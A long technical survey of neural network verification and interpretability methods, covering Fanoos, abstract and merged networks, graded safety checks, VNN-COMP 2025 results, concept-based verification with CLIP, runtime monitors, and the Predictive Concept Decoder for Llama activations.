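Suppose the user asks instead when $y$ is above 0.8, and sets the minimum side length to 0.25. If every cut halves a box, two boxes remain. In one, $x_1$ is at most 0.25 and $x_2$ is at least 0.75, and in the other the inputs are swapped. With suitable predicates, the answer might read "one input is low and the other is high". This description covers every input that gives an output above 0.8, but it also covers $x_1 = 0.25$, $x_2 = 0.75$, where $y$ is only 0.5.

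### From boxes to words

In a separate search for words, Fanoos collects the predicates that hold throughout each surviving box and tries to find the most specific ones. It samples points at growing distances outside the box and keeps the predicates that stop being true closest to it. For a box that spans 62 to 69 km/h, "between 60 and 70 km/h" is more specific than "faster than walking pace" because it fails just outside the box, while the other stays true much farther out.

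It then picks predicates one at a time, each time preferring the one that describes the most boxes with variables not yet described. A second pass removes predicates that others have made unnecessary. If no predicate fits a box, the answer gives the box's number ranges directly. Without this fallback, the answer might be unsound because it could omit a region that the vocabulary has no word for. In the earlier example of a car whose vocabulary lacks "wheelchair", the user would get an unhelpful string of numbers rather than a misleading omission, but only for quantities that are among the network's inputs.

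The finished answer is a list of descriptions joined by "or". Each description is listed with two estimates, one of the total share of the boxes' volume that it covers and one of the share that only it covers.

If the answer is too detailed or too vague, the user can ask for a more or less abstract one. Fanoos then changes its settings, such as the minimum box size and how readily it merges neighbouring boxes, and computes a new answer. Merging may make a box slightly bigger but never smaller, so it can't remove a real case. The user can also return to an earlier answer or tell Fanoos to stop using a particular predicate.

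Bayani and Mitsch show a session with a network that balances a double pendulum, which is two poles joined end to end on a moving cart. The user asks in which circumstances the controller applies a torque of high magnitude while the first pole is rotating slowly. Fanoos returns 32 descriptions. The user requests something more abstract and gets three:

- the second pole is not near its target position
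- the second pole is rotating fast
- the second pole is to the right, and the network's own estimate of how well things are going is very low

Because a solver answers this question, the list should be complete, so an engineer can also use it to identify when the controller never applies a high torque. Suppose the first pole is rotating slowly, and the second is near its target, not rotating fast and not to the right. None of the three descriptions applies, so the engineer can conclude, without inspecting any weights, that the controller never applies a high torque in that situation.

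### Which of its answers are guaranteed

Answers to solver questions are sound, meaning that they include every situation in which the behavior occurs. If the answer to "When do you speed up?" leaves out a situation, the car doesn't speed up in that situation. However, the answer may also list situations in which the car may not speed up.

Answers to "usually" questions have no such guarantee. Fanoos samples points in each box and discards the box if none of them satisfies the question. Bayani and Mitsch offer this option because a formal answer can include cases that almost never arise, like a car being at exactly the minimum permitted distance from a wall. Leaving these cases out improves answers about general tendencies, but it is a serious weakness when the question is about rare disasters. If one point in a million in a box is dangerous, a thousand random samples have about a 0.1% chance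 of finding one.

The guarantee also covers only inputs within the stated bounds. In the paper's other test case, a model predicts a computer's processor usage from five measurements. Bayani and Mitsch set each measurement's range from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Each range therefore leaves out about a tenth of the data, and between a tenth and a half of all records fall outside at least one of the five. A proved "never" does not apply to those records, and safety problems often arise in unusual conditions. For the pendulum, Bayani and Mitsch made the box wider than the range seen in typical simulated runs so that users could ask about rare situations.

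The proof is about the method, so a bug in the code could still drop a box. Bayani and Mitsch write in one version of the paper that an answer "never excludes cases", but in a longer version that it never "intentionally" does so.

### What the tests measured

The pendulum controller has seven inputs and two outputs, the torque and an estimate of how good the current state is. The processor model is a polynomial with terms up to the third degree, not a neural network. Bayani and Mitsch ran more than 130 simulated conversations about the two systems, with randomly generated questions followed by requests for more or less abstract answers. They tested whether the answers changed in the direction requested.

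When the simulated user asked for a less abstract answer about the processor model, the median change was about 8,400 more boxes and seven more descriptions. A request for a more abstract answer removed about 8,700 boxes and seven or eight descriptions. Changes for the pendulum were smaller, with two more boxes and two more descriptions when the user asked for less abstraction, and 16 fewer boxes and two or three fewer descriptions when the user asked for more. The researchers also labelled each predicate as more or less abstract by their own judgement, and the wording mostly shifted as they expected.

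For the pendulum, making an answer less abstract reduced the total volume of its boxes by a median of about 17% of the whole input space. Both answers to a solver question must include every real case, so any region that appears only in the more abstract answer is a false alarm. This reasoning doesn't apply to "usually" questions, which the median also includes. An engineer who gets an alarming but vague answer should ask for a finer one before redesigning the controller.

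However, nobody in these tests was trying to reach a safety conclusion. The users were simulated, and the systems contained no known hazards. The results show that the level of detail can be adjusted, but not whether real engineers would ask the right questions or interpret the answers correctly.

### Merging neurons

Fanoos simplifies the description of what a network does. Another approach is to simplify the network itself. If several neurons in a layer behave almost alike, one neuron can replace them all, and the smaller network takes less time to check. The difficulty is making sure that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original.

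Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, do this by replacing exact weights with sets of possible weights. Consider two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, whose values the output unit simply adds. A merged version is

$$y' = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\,x_1 - x_2), \qquad 0.9 \le w \le 1.$$

For any given input, changing $w$ smoothly from 0.9 to 1 moves the merged unit from the value of one original unit to the value of the other. At some point it equals their average, and twice that average is the original output. The merged network can therefore produce every output the original can, so if we prove that it never produces some output, the original never does either. It can also produce slightly more. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the original output is at most 1.9 and the merged one at most 2.

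Merging units that behave differently loosens the limit on the output much more. The two hidden units in the earlier example respond to opposite differences, so merging them gives each input a weight anywhere between −1 and 1, and the limit rises to 4. The true maximum is 1, and plain interval propagation gave a limit of 2.

Earlier work of this kind used only intervals and ReLU units. Sotoudeh and Thakur extend it to more precise sets of weights and to other activation functions, and identify the conditions an activation function must meet for the merged network to be sound.

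*DeepAbstract*, by Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), runs the network on sample inputs, groups neurons that give similar values, and merges each group into one of its neurons. The kept neuron takes over the outgoing weights of the others. The result is an ordinary network with exact weights, but its outputs don't necessarily include all of the original's. *DeepAbstract* therefore derives limits on the error that merging introduces in ReLU networks. If the two networks never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ within the bounds, and the small one never exceeds $c - \varepsilon$, the large one never exceeds $c$.

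In the example, keeping only the first unit and doubling its weight gives $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which differs from the original output by at most 0.1. The error limit has to hold for every input in the box. Two neurons can agree on every sample and still disagree on an untested input, so similarity on samples is a good reason to try merging them but doesn't prove that the error stays within the limit.

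A merged network is still a set of weights, so a person can't read it much more easily than the original. Its advantage is speed, and the gain depends on how much repetition remains in the network after training. Researchers have also built proofs for small models from explanations of how the models work, but someone has to understand the model first.

### Grading the danger

The two possible answers to a standard verification query, safe and unsafe, are often too crude. For example, a car's network should brake hard when a person is ten metres ahead. Braking gently would be a mistake, coasting would be worse, and speeding up would be worst. If the query counts any departure from hard braking as unsafe, a network that sometimes brakes a little too gently gets the same answer as one that might run the person over. Counting only speeding up as unsafe would let a network that coasts towards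 the person pass.

*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) lets the user arrange unsafe outputs in a hierarchy of levels. The method computes a set that contains all the outputs the network can reach and compares it with each level. It can also rank inputs that cause violations by severity.

Grading suits sound summaries because their limits tighten step by step. Suppose that in the small network an output above 1 is worrying, above 1.5 is dangerous and above 2 is catastrophic. One pass of interval propagation rules out the catastrophic level. One cut then rules out the dangerous level, and cutting both inputs rules out the worrying level. A yes-or-no query with a threshold of 1 would have returned "don't know" after the first two steps, although each had proved something useful. With grading, an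 investigator who runs out of time can report the levels ruled out so far.

The paper proves that the graded problem is NP-complete, which means that its solutions can be checked quickly by a computer and that it is as hard as any other problem with that property, such as 3-SAT. Ordinary verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, so the extra detail doesn't move the question into a harder class. Grading can't be easier in the worst case, because a hierarchy with a single level is just the ordinary problem. The paper reports that its approach needs at most as much effort as a yes-or-no check and sometimes less, and it includes tests on a simulated robot-navigation task and standard benchmarks.

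The levels depend on the user's judgement. The user has to decide, for example, that coasting is worse than gentle braking, and a proof about the levels can't show that this order is right. A level that the method can't rule out may also be a false alarm.

### How large a network these methods can handle

The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of what verification tools can do. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points and a wrong answer loses 150. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In July 2026 there were thirteen tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line limits with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues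 report these results for it:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

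The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but each query about it concerns one photograph and small changes to its pixels, in some cases to a single pixel. A proof shows that no change of that size leads to the wrong label for that photograph, but it doesn't cover other photographs. Although the aircraft networks are about ten thousand times smaller, their queries cover whole regions of possible encounters, which is much closer to what a regulator means by "never".

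Transformers are harder to verify. The two transformers in the transformer set have two or three layers and classify tiny pictures with about 60% accuracy. Even with one standard component replaced by a simpler one, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unresolved after 100 seconds each. Another set contains image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

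One tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved. This score doesn't establish that its proofs are correct, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where a standard attack found a counterexample. A faulty tool that answered "safe" every time would probably get the same score. The designers warn that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

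Soundness is a practical problem for these programs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools. Most came from Agate, an early prototype whose author blames a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

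Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a case very close to the limit can come out differently on different software. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that it allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a regulator who receives the answer "never" is trusting large, complicated software and would benefit from running a second tool.

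The sentence classifiers are the closest examples to questions about language models. They are meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. The query is whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all these lists. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, it gave a wrong answer somewhere. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, because a box also contains the points between the sentences. A proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box.

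Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is nearly 1,300 times the size of VGG-16 and about two million times the size of the transformers in the competition. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper called *ZonoGPT*, which, judging by its title, is a step towards verifying large GPT models.

Even a much faster tool would need a precise statement of what to check. A pixel query covers a natural set of inputs, every picture within a small distance of a given one. For the aircraft networks, five numbers describe the encounter and the danger is a wrong turn, so the engineers could write down the property before anyone tried to prove it. A safety question about a language model, such as whether it ever helps someone build a weapon, concerns all possible conversations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,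 there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens, and nobody has a formula that picks out the harmful replies.

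## Checking statements about visual concepts with a solver

The competition tools check rules about pixels, or about a few numbers that describe an aircraft encounter. But someone responsible for an image classifier may want to check a rule about what is in the picture, such as that when the classifier predicts "truck", it should have picked up wheels more strongly than ears. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for such rules, Con_spec, and a way to check them with a solver. A second neural network gives the words in the rules their meaning, so the answer depends on that network as well as on the subject network.

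### What a Con_spec rule means

Con_spec has two basic statements. $\mathrm{predict}(x,c)$ means that the classifier assigns image $x$ to class $c$. It is true only if $c$ alone has the highest score, so a tie makes it false. A *strength predicate*, $con_1 > con_2$, means that one concept is more strongly present in $x$ than another. Users combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or". The truck rule, with $x$ left out for brevity, is

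$$\mathrm{predict}(\mathrm{truck}) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{wheels} > \mathrm{ears}.$$

The language compares concepts with each other and has no absolute scale. To write "the image has wheels", Mangal and colleagues define $\mathrm{hasCon}(x,\mathrm{wheels})$, which means that the concept "wheels" scores higher than every other concept on a list. In practice they limit the list to concepts irrelevant to the image. An image without wheels can therefore satisfy the statement if everything else on the list scores even lower.

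Whether a formula is true depends on the classifier, the image and a *concept map*, which assigns each concept name a function from images to numbers. For example, wheels > ears is true for an image if its number for wheels is larger than its number for ears. A classifier satisfies a formula on a set of images $B$ if the formula is true for every image in $B$. The definition allows any concept map, including an inaccurate one.

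### From concept names to numbers

Mangal and colleagues build their concept map from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. To find a direction for "metallic", the researchers average the embeddings of many captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". They measure the strength of the concept in an image by the cosine similarity between this average and the image's embedding. Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't need images labelled for each concept, only the captions.

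So far the numbers describe CLIP rather than the subject network. To connect the two, the researchers split the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding $w$, and a head, which turns $w$ into class scores. They then fit an affine map, a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$, that makes $Mw + d$ as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image, on average over the training images. This idea comes from *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), which reports that a single linear layer can translate between the embeddings of very different vision models surprisingly well. With $q_{con}$ as the averaged caption vector, the strength of a concept in image $x$ is

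$$\mathrm{rep}(con)(x) = \cos\big(M f_{enc}(x) + d,\; q_{con}\big).$$

Both the class scores and the concept strengths now depend on the image only through $w = f_{enc}(x)$. Mangal and colleagues use this to prove that the classifier satisfies a rule on $B$ exactly when its head satisfies the rule on $f_{enc}(B)$, the set of embeddings of the images in $B$. The proof is by induction. The equivalence holds for the two basic statements, and "not", "and" and "or" preserve it. The solver can therefore ignore the classifier's convolutional layers and CLIP's image encoder, which are by far the largest parts.

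The rest is linear if the head is a single linear layer, with weights $A$ and biases $b$. Cosine similarity is not linear, but comparing two concepts divides both sides by the length of the same vector $z = Mw + d$, so that length cancels. To check the truck rule, the solver looks for an embedding that breaks it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& l_i \le w_i \le u_i && \text{for every entry } i \text{ of } w,\\
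& (A_{truck} - A_k)\cdot w + b_{truck} - b_k \ge 0 && \text{for every other class } k,\\
& z \cdot \left(\frac{q_{ears}}{\lVert q_{ears}\rVert} - \frac{q_{wheels}}{\lVert q_{wheels}\rVert}\right) \ge \varepsilon, && z = Mw + d.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line keeps $w$ inside a chosen box, the second makes truck the top class, and the third makes ears stronger than wheels by a margin $\varepsilon$. If there is no solution with $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the rule holds throughout the box. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, and the largest possible $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the rule fails. Each check takes at most a few seconds.

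The box is an addition to the theorem, which concerns the exact set $f_{enc}(B)$. Computing that set would require analysing the whole encoder, which the method is designed to avoid. The proof doesn't cover any image in $B$ whose embedding is outside the box.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the embedding has only two entries, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The head scores "truck" as $w_1$ and "cat" as $w_2$, and the concept map gives wheels the strength $w_1$ and ears the strength $w_2$. The classifier predicts truck when $w_1 > w_2$, which is also when wheels are stronger than ears, so the rule holds for every embedding.

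Changing the concept map can break the rule even if the network's weights stay the same. For example, a new map might compute the strength of ears as $w_2 + 0.2w_1$. At the point $(1, 0.9)$, the classifier still predicts truck, but wheels have strength 1 and ears have strength 1.1, so the rule fails. With the new map, the rule holds only where $w_2 < 0.8w_1$, so an investigator could get a proof again by choosing a box inside that area.

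Either the first map hid a real problem or the second raised a false alarm, depending on which map is right. The solver can't determine which, because it takes the concept map as given. A proof in Con_spec is therefore about the network, the map and the box together. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the meaning the map gives to the words.

### The ResNet18 case study

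In 2024, Mangal and colleagues tried the method on ResNet18, an image classifier of modest size by current standards. They used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, in which people have marked 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and ears. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP classified 98.79% correctly by choosing the class whose caption best matched the image. Both models produce embeddings with 512 entries.

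The researchers counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images in that class had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 strength predicates for trucks and 522 across all ten classes. The solver checked only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images.

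They drew the boxes in three ways, each time recording the lowest and highest value of every embedding entry over some group of images:

- all images that the classifier assigned to the class
- only those that it assigned to the class correctly
- smaller groups that activated similar patterns of neurons, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and ten for cars.

Violations were smaller for correctly classified images than for all images assigned to the class, and overall they were smaller still in the boxes for similar neuron patterns. The researchers expected the first improvement, reasoning that a classifier should follow the rules more often when it is right. But the box for correctly classified images lies inside the box for all images assigned to the class, so its largest violation could not have been bigger, whatever the classifier had learned. Among the truck rules, "rectangular > patterned"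 had the smallest violation and "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one.

Every rule held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these boxes contained a single input, so the proof showed no more than running the network once would have. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They also checked CLIP itself, using boxes centred on the average embedding of each class, and found a counterexample in every case. The violation was about 0.3 when the box extended a quarter of a standard deviation either way, and about 6 when it extended two.

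Rules satisfied by 95% of the images often fail because most of the combinations of 512 entries that a box allows probably match no photograph. The researchers attribute many of the violations to such noise. A counterexample in this study is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the classifier, unless someone can find an image that produces it.

### Whether "wheels" means wheels

Mangal and colleagues address doubts about the concept map by validating it statistically. For each class, they measured how often test images satisfied the strength predicates they expected that class to satisfy. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for predicates involving "text". The pattern was similar for CLIP's own embeddings and for embeddings mapped from ResNet18. They also propose verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well, and expect better vision-language models to provide better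 maps.

The affine map had an $R^2$ of 0.786 on test data, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The unexplained variation can matter for individual images. CLIP classified one photograph of a plane correctly, while ResNet18 predicted "ship". When the researchers mapped ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also predicted "ship". The mapped embedding therefore differs from CLIP's own embedding of this photograph, though it may better describe what ResNet18 had encoded.

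A more serious problem is that the map may pass a class-by-class check by recognising trucks rather than wheels. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's scores depend on a concept being visible by comparing images from one class with and without a given part, such as birds with and without a visible tail. In a bird collection, the average score was 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it, but 12.73 for images from another class that lacked it. In repeated samples, the group without the part scored higher half the time, as it would by chance. The rate was 40% on both ImageNet photographs and a collection of monuments.

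If "wheels" behaves the same way on RIVAL10, a truck with its wheels hidden would score about as high as one with its wheels in view. The truck rule would then mean roughly that when the classifier predicts truck, its embedding resembles those of trucks. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the classifier detected the wheels. Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test RIVAL10 or strength predicates, so we don't know how large the problem is there. A better validation would compare images of the same class with and without the concept, which RIVAL10's labels should allow.

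Even with a perfect concept map, the truck rule, like a linear probe, would not show whether the head *uses* the wheels. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test this by erasing concepts. They map the embedding into CLIP's space, set the strength of chosen concepts to zero, map the result back and run the head on it. They look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when everything else in the vocabulary is erased, and minimal sets whose erasure changes it. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone preserved the prediction. An engineer would want to know this, since a ship can also be on the open sea.

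Testing every combination of 200 or 300 concepts is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, they can check whether a given set is sufficient by running the head once. They support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it. One of their three erasure methods often changed the predictions of another classifier, VGG19, even when it had erased nothing, and they stopped using that method on VGG19.

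### Pairing a region with a monitor

A box drawn around training data can leave out inputs that the network later receives. To address this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had already proposed checking at run time whether each new input falls inside the region used in the proof. They studied an Audi network that computes the next point and direction for a car to follow from camera images. One rule they wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

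To define "the road bends to the right", they trained a small classifier on the activations of a late layer, using images that people had labelled. They then checked only the layers after it. For each neuron in that layer, they recorded the lowest and highest values over the training images. A solver then searched within those limits for an activation that the small classifier classifies as a right bend but that leads to steering far left.

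If the solver finds no counterexample, the proof covers every activation within the limits. In the car, a monitor compares each new activation with the same limits and warns when a value falls outside them. The proof therefore applies to every image that doesn't trigger a warning, and the steering may still be correct for those that do. A smaller region makes proofs easier but causes more warnings. The ResNet18 boxes that contained a single input would trigger a warning on almost every new photograph.

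Cheng and colleagues often found limits on single neurons too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the truck example, suppose the concept map computes the strength of ears as $w_2 + 0.2w_1$ and the training trucks have embeddings $(1, 0.7)$ and $(0.5, 0.3)$, which both satisfy the rule. The box around them has $w_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and $w_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. It contains $(0.6, 0.55)$, where the classifier predicts truck but ears have strength 0.67 and wheels only 0.6. In the training data, $w_1 - w_2$ was always between 0.2 and 0.3. Adding this limit, which a monitor can check with one subtraction, excludes the counterexample and makes the rule hold throughout the region.

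Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved the rule about steering far left, provided that activations stay within the limits. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends to the right, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other conditions, such as vehicles in neighbouring lanes, the small classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need. The layers that are easiest to verify may therefore no longer contain the concept in the rule.

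The monitor also can't detect a right bend that the small classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. They say that the proof then gives a guarantee with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the network behaved safely on the training images. This guarantee can sound stronger than it is. If 2% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses half of them, $\gamma$ is 1% and the guarantee holds with probability 99%, but the proof covers only half of the right bends.

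### Comparing new images with past mistakes

A monitor can also use the concepts themselves. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses strength predicates as statistics instead of attempting formal proof, with the same ResNet18, CLIP model and RIVAL10 images as the 2024 study. Its summary is a *semantic heatmap*, an 18-by-18 grid with the concepts along both sides and one strength predicate in each cell. For a single image, each cell is 1 if its predicate is true and 0 if it is false. For a group of images, each cell holds the share of images for which its predicate is true.

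The researchers first used the summaries to locate errors. ResNet18 got 163 test images wrong, and CLIP got 145 of those right. For each of the 145, they mapped ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and let CLIP's classifier label it. If the label was wrong, they blamed ResNet18's encoder, and if it was right, they blamed the head. This gave 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors. To test the method, they damaged the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights:

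| Where the damage was | Errors blamed on the encoder | Errors blamed on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one late block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method worked well when the damage was in the head or spread through the encoder, but it attributed most of the damage to the wrong part when the damage was in one late block of the encoder.

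Heatmaps then suggested which concepts were involved. Several predicates about wheels and text were true at rates 25 to 45 percentage points higher or lower among trucks with encoder errors than among correctly classified trucks. Only eight trucks had encoder errors, however, so each one accounts for 12.5 points. The differences could help an engineer decide which pictures to collect next, but the sample is too small to support a conclusion about the cause.

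To detect errors at run time, Hu and colleagues built two heatmaps for each class the network can predict, one from good inputs and one from bad inputs that received the same label. They set each cell to 1 if its predicate held for at least 60% of the group, and to 0 otherwise. The monitor builds a heatmap for each new image and compares it with both. It measures the similarity of two heatmaps as the number of cells that are 1 in both, divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. The monitor flags the image if its heatmap is more similar to the bad one.

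The bad inputs were either ordinary mistakes or adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. PGD, FAB and FGSM are standard methods for making them. The researchers built the heatmaps from three quarters of the images and tested on the rest, with these overall results:

| Bad inputs | Bad inputs flagged | Good inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited change per pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
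| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD, limited total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The 9.7% is less worrying because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those altered images correctly. For the stronger attacks, the monitor missed about a quarter to a third of the altered images. It had also been given examples of each attack in advance, so these figures may not apply to new attacks.

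The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of about 80% for ordinary mistakes, but the overall rate in its results is 16.3%. The rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, which can't average to 16.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The test quarter contained only about 40 misclassified images, or roughly four per class, so the class rates would be unreliable in any case. If the overall figures are right, the monitor would flag about five of the 33 mistakes among 1,000 ordinary images and raise about 47 false alarms. Running CLIP on every image would do much better on this data set, since CLIP gave the right answer for 145 of the 163 images the classifier got wrong. But Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow to run alongside the classifier, and they found that changes in brightness badly reduced its accuracy.

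Concept statistics may be more useful alongside other evidence. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calculates how often each concept's presence in an image coincides with a wrong prediction, using the same kind of affine map to extract concepts from new images. It combines this score with the classifier's uncertainty and the image's distance from known examples, then ranks unlabelled images so that people can inspect the most suspicious ones first. Across three classifiers, including one for ImageNet, the combined method found 18.3% more distinct faults on average than existing methods for the same number of inspected images. This result doesn't show how much the concepts contributed, because it measures the whole combination. Errors are also more acceptable in a ranking than in a car's monitor, because a false alarm in the ranking takes only a few seconds of someone's labelling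 time.

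## Answering questions from a short list of learned concepts

The image monitors compare a few concepts that people chose in advance. A language model deals with so many subjects that a hand-written list would leave most of them out, and investigators want to ask open-ended questions, such as why the model refused a request. In December 2025, Huang and colleagues at the AI research organisation Transluce published the Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), a system that learns its vocabulary from data and answers such questions in plain English. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a reader answers questions from those concepts without seeing the activation. The subject network is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with 8 billion parameters.

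### From an activation to sixteen concepts

The encoder handles one token at a time. It takes the activation $a$ from layer 15 of the subject network's 32 layers, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and computes

$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}\big).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is the direction of one concept, so $W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}$ is a list of 32,768 strengths. TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the others to zero. The matrix $W_{emb}$ then turns the result into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The researchers feed such vectors into the reader's lowest layer as if they were tokens and add the question as ordinary text. The reader is a copy of the subject network with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training changes while the original weights stay fixed.

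The encoder never receives the question. If it did, it could work out the answer to a question such as whether the model is using a hint, then activate one arbitrary concept for "yes" and another for "no". The reader would score well, but a person inspecting the list would learn nothing about the activation. Without the question, the encoder has to pass on concepts that help with many questions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a similar separation with free text instead of concepts. One model reconstructs a text from an activation without receiving any question, and a second model answers from that text alone.

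At 16 concepts per token, a prompt of 50 tokens produces 800 entries, far more than most people would read. The choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can also carry up to about 196 bits of information, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so in principle the encoder could pass on the exact wording of the prompt. TopK also keeps the strengths of the 16 concepts, so the PCD can leak information through these numbers, as concept bottleneck models do. Huang and colleagues don't measure how much it leaks.

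### Training on ordinary text

Pretraining needs no labelled examples. The researchers take passages of web text and cut each into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The subject network processes the prefix and the middle, the encoder summarises the activations at the middle tokens, and the reader has to predict the suffix. If $s^{(t)}$ is the suffix's $t$-th token and $\mathcal{E}$ stands for the encoder, the loss is

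$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s^{(t)} \mid s^{(1)},\ldots,s^{(t-1)},\; \mathcal{E}(a^{(1)},\ldots,a^{(16)})\big).$$

The loss is low when the reader gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. Training adjusts the encoder and the reader together, so the encoder learns to pass on whatever helps with prediction. The reader doesn't receive the prefix, so it can get information from the prefix only through the concepts. For example, if the prefix introduces a divorce lawyer and the middle only describes her phone call, an active concept for legal matters makes the suffix easier to predict.

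The suffix is text from the web, not the subject network's own output, so pretraining teaches the reader how a text is likely to continue. This is only indirect evidence of what the network will do. Huang and colleagues also tried training the reader to match the subject network's predictions. They expected this to work better, but the interpretability of the concepts stopped improving earlier.

Another difficulty is that many concepts fall out of use. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of them died, meaning that they no longer reached the top 16 for any token. The researchers added a second loss to revive them. For each activation $a$, it finds the 500 concepts that have been inactive over the last million tokens but whose directions $w_i$ have the largest dot product with $a$. With $I$ as the set of these concepts, the loss is

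$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = -\frac{\varepsilon}{500}\sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.0001.$$

Lowering this loss turns the unused directions slightly towards $a$, so they are more likely to reach the top 16 when a similar activation occurs. This kept more than 90% of the concepts active.

### How the concepts get their labels

Huang and colleagues named the learned directions using a method that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed for single neurons in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The method collects the text excerpts on which a neuron is most active, and a language model writes several descriptions of what they have in common. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of new text. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, and the highest-scoring description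 becomes the label. For one neuron, a description about technical information scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86.

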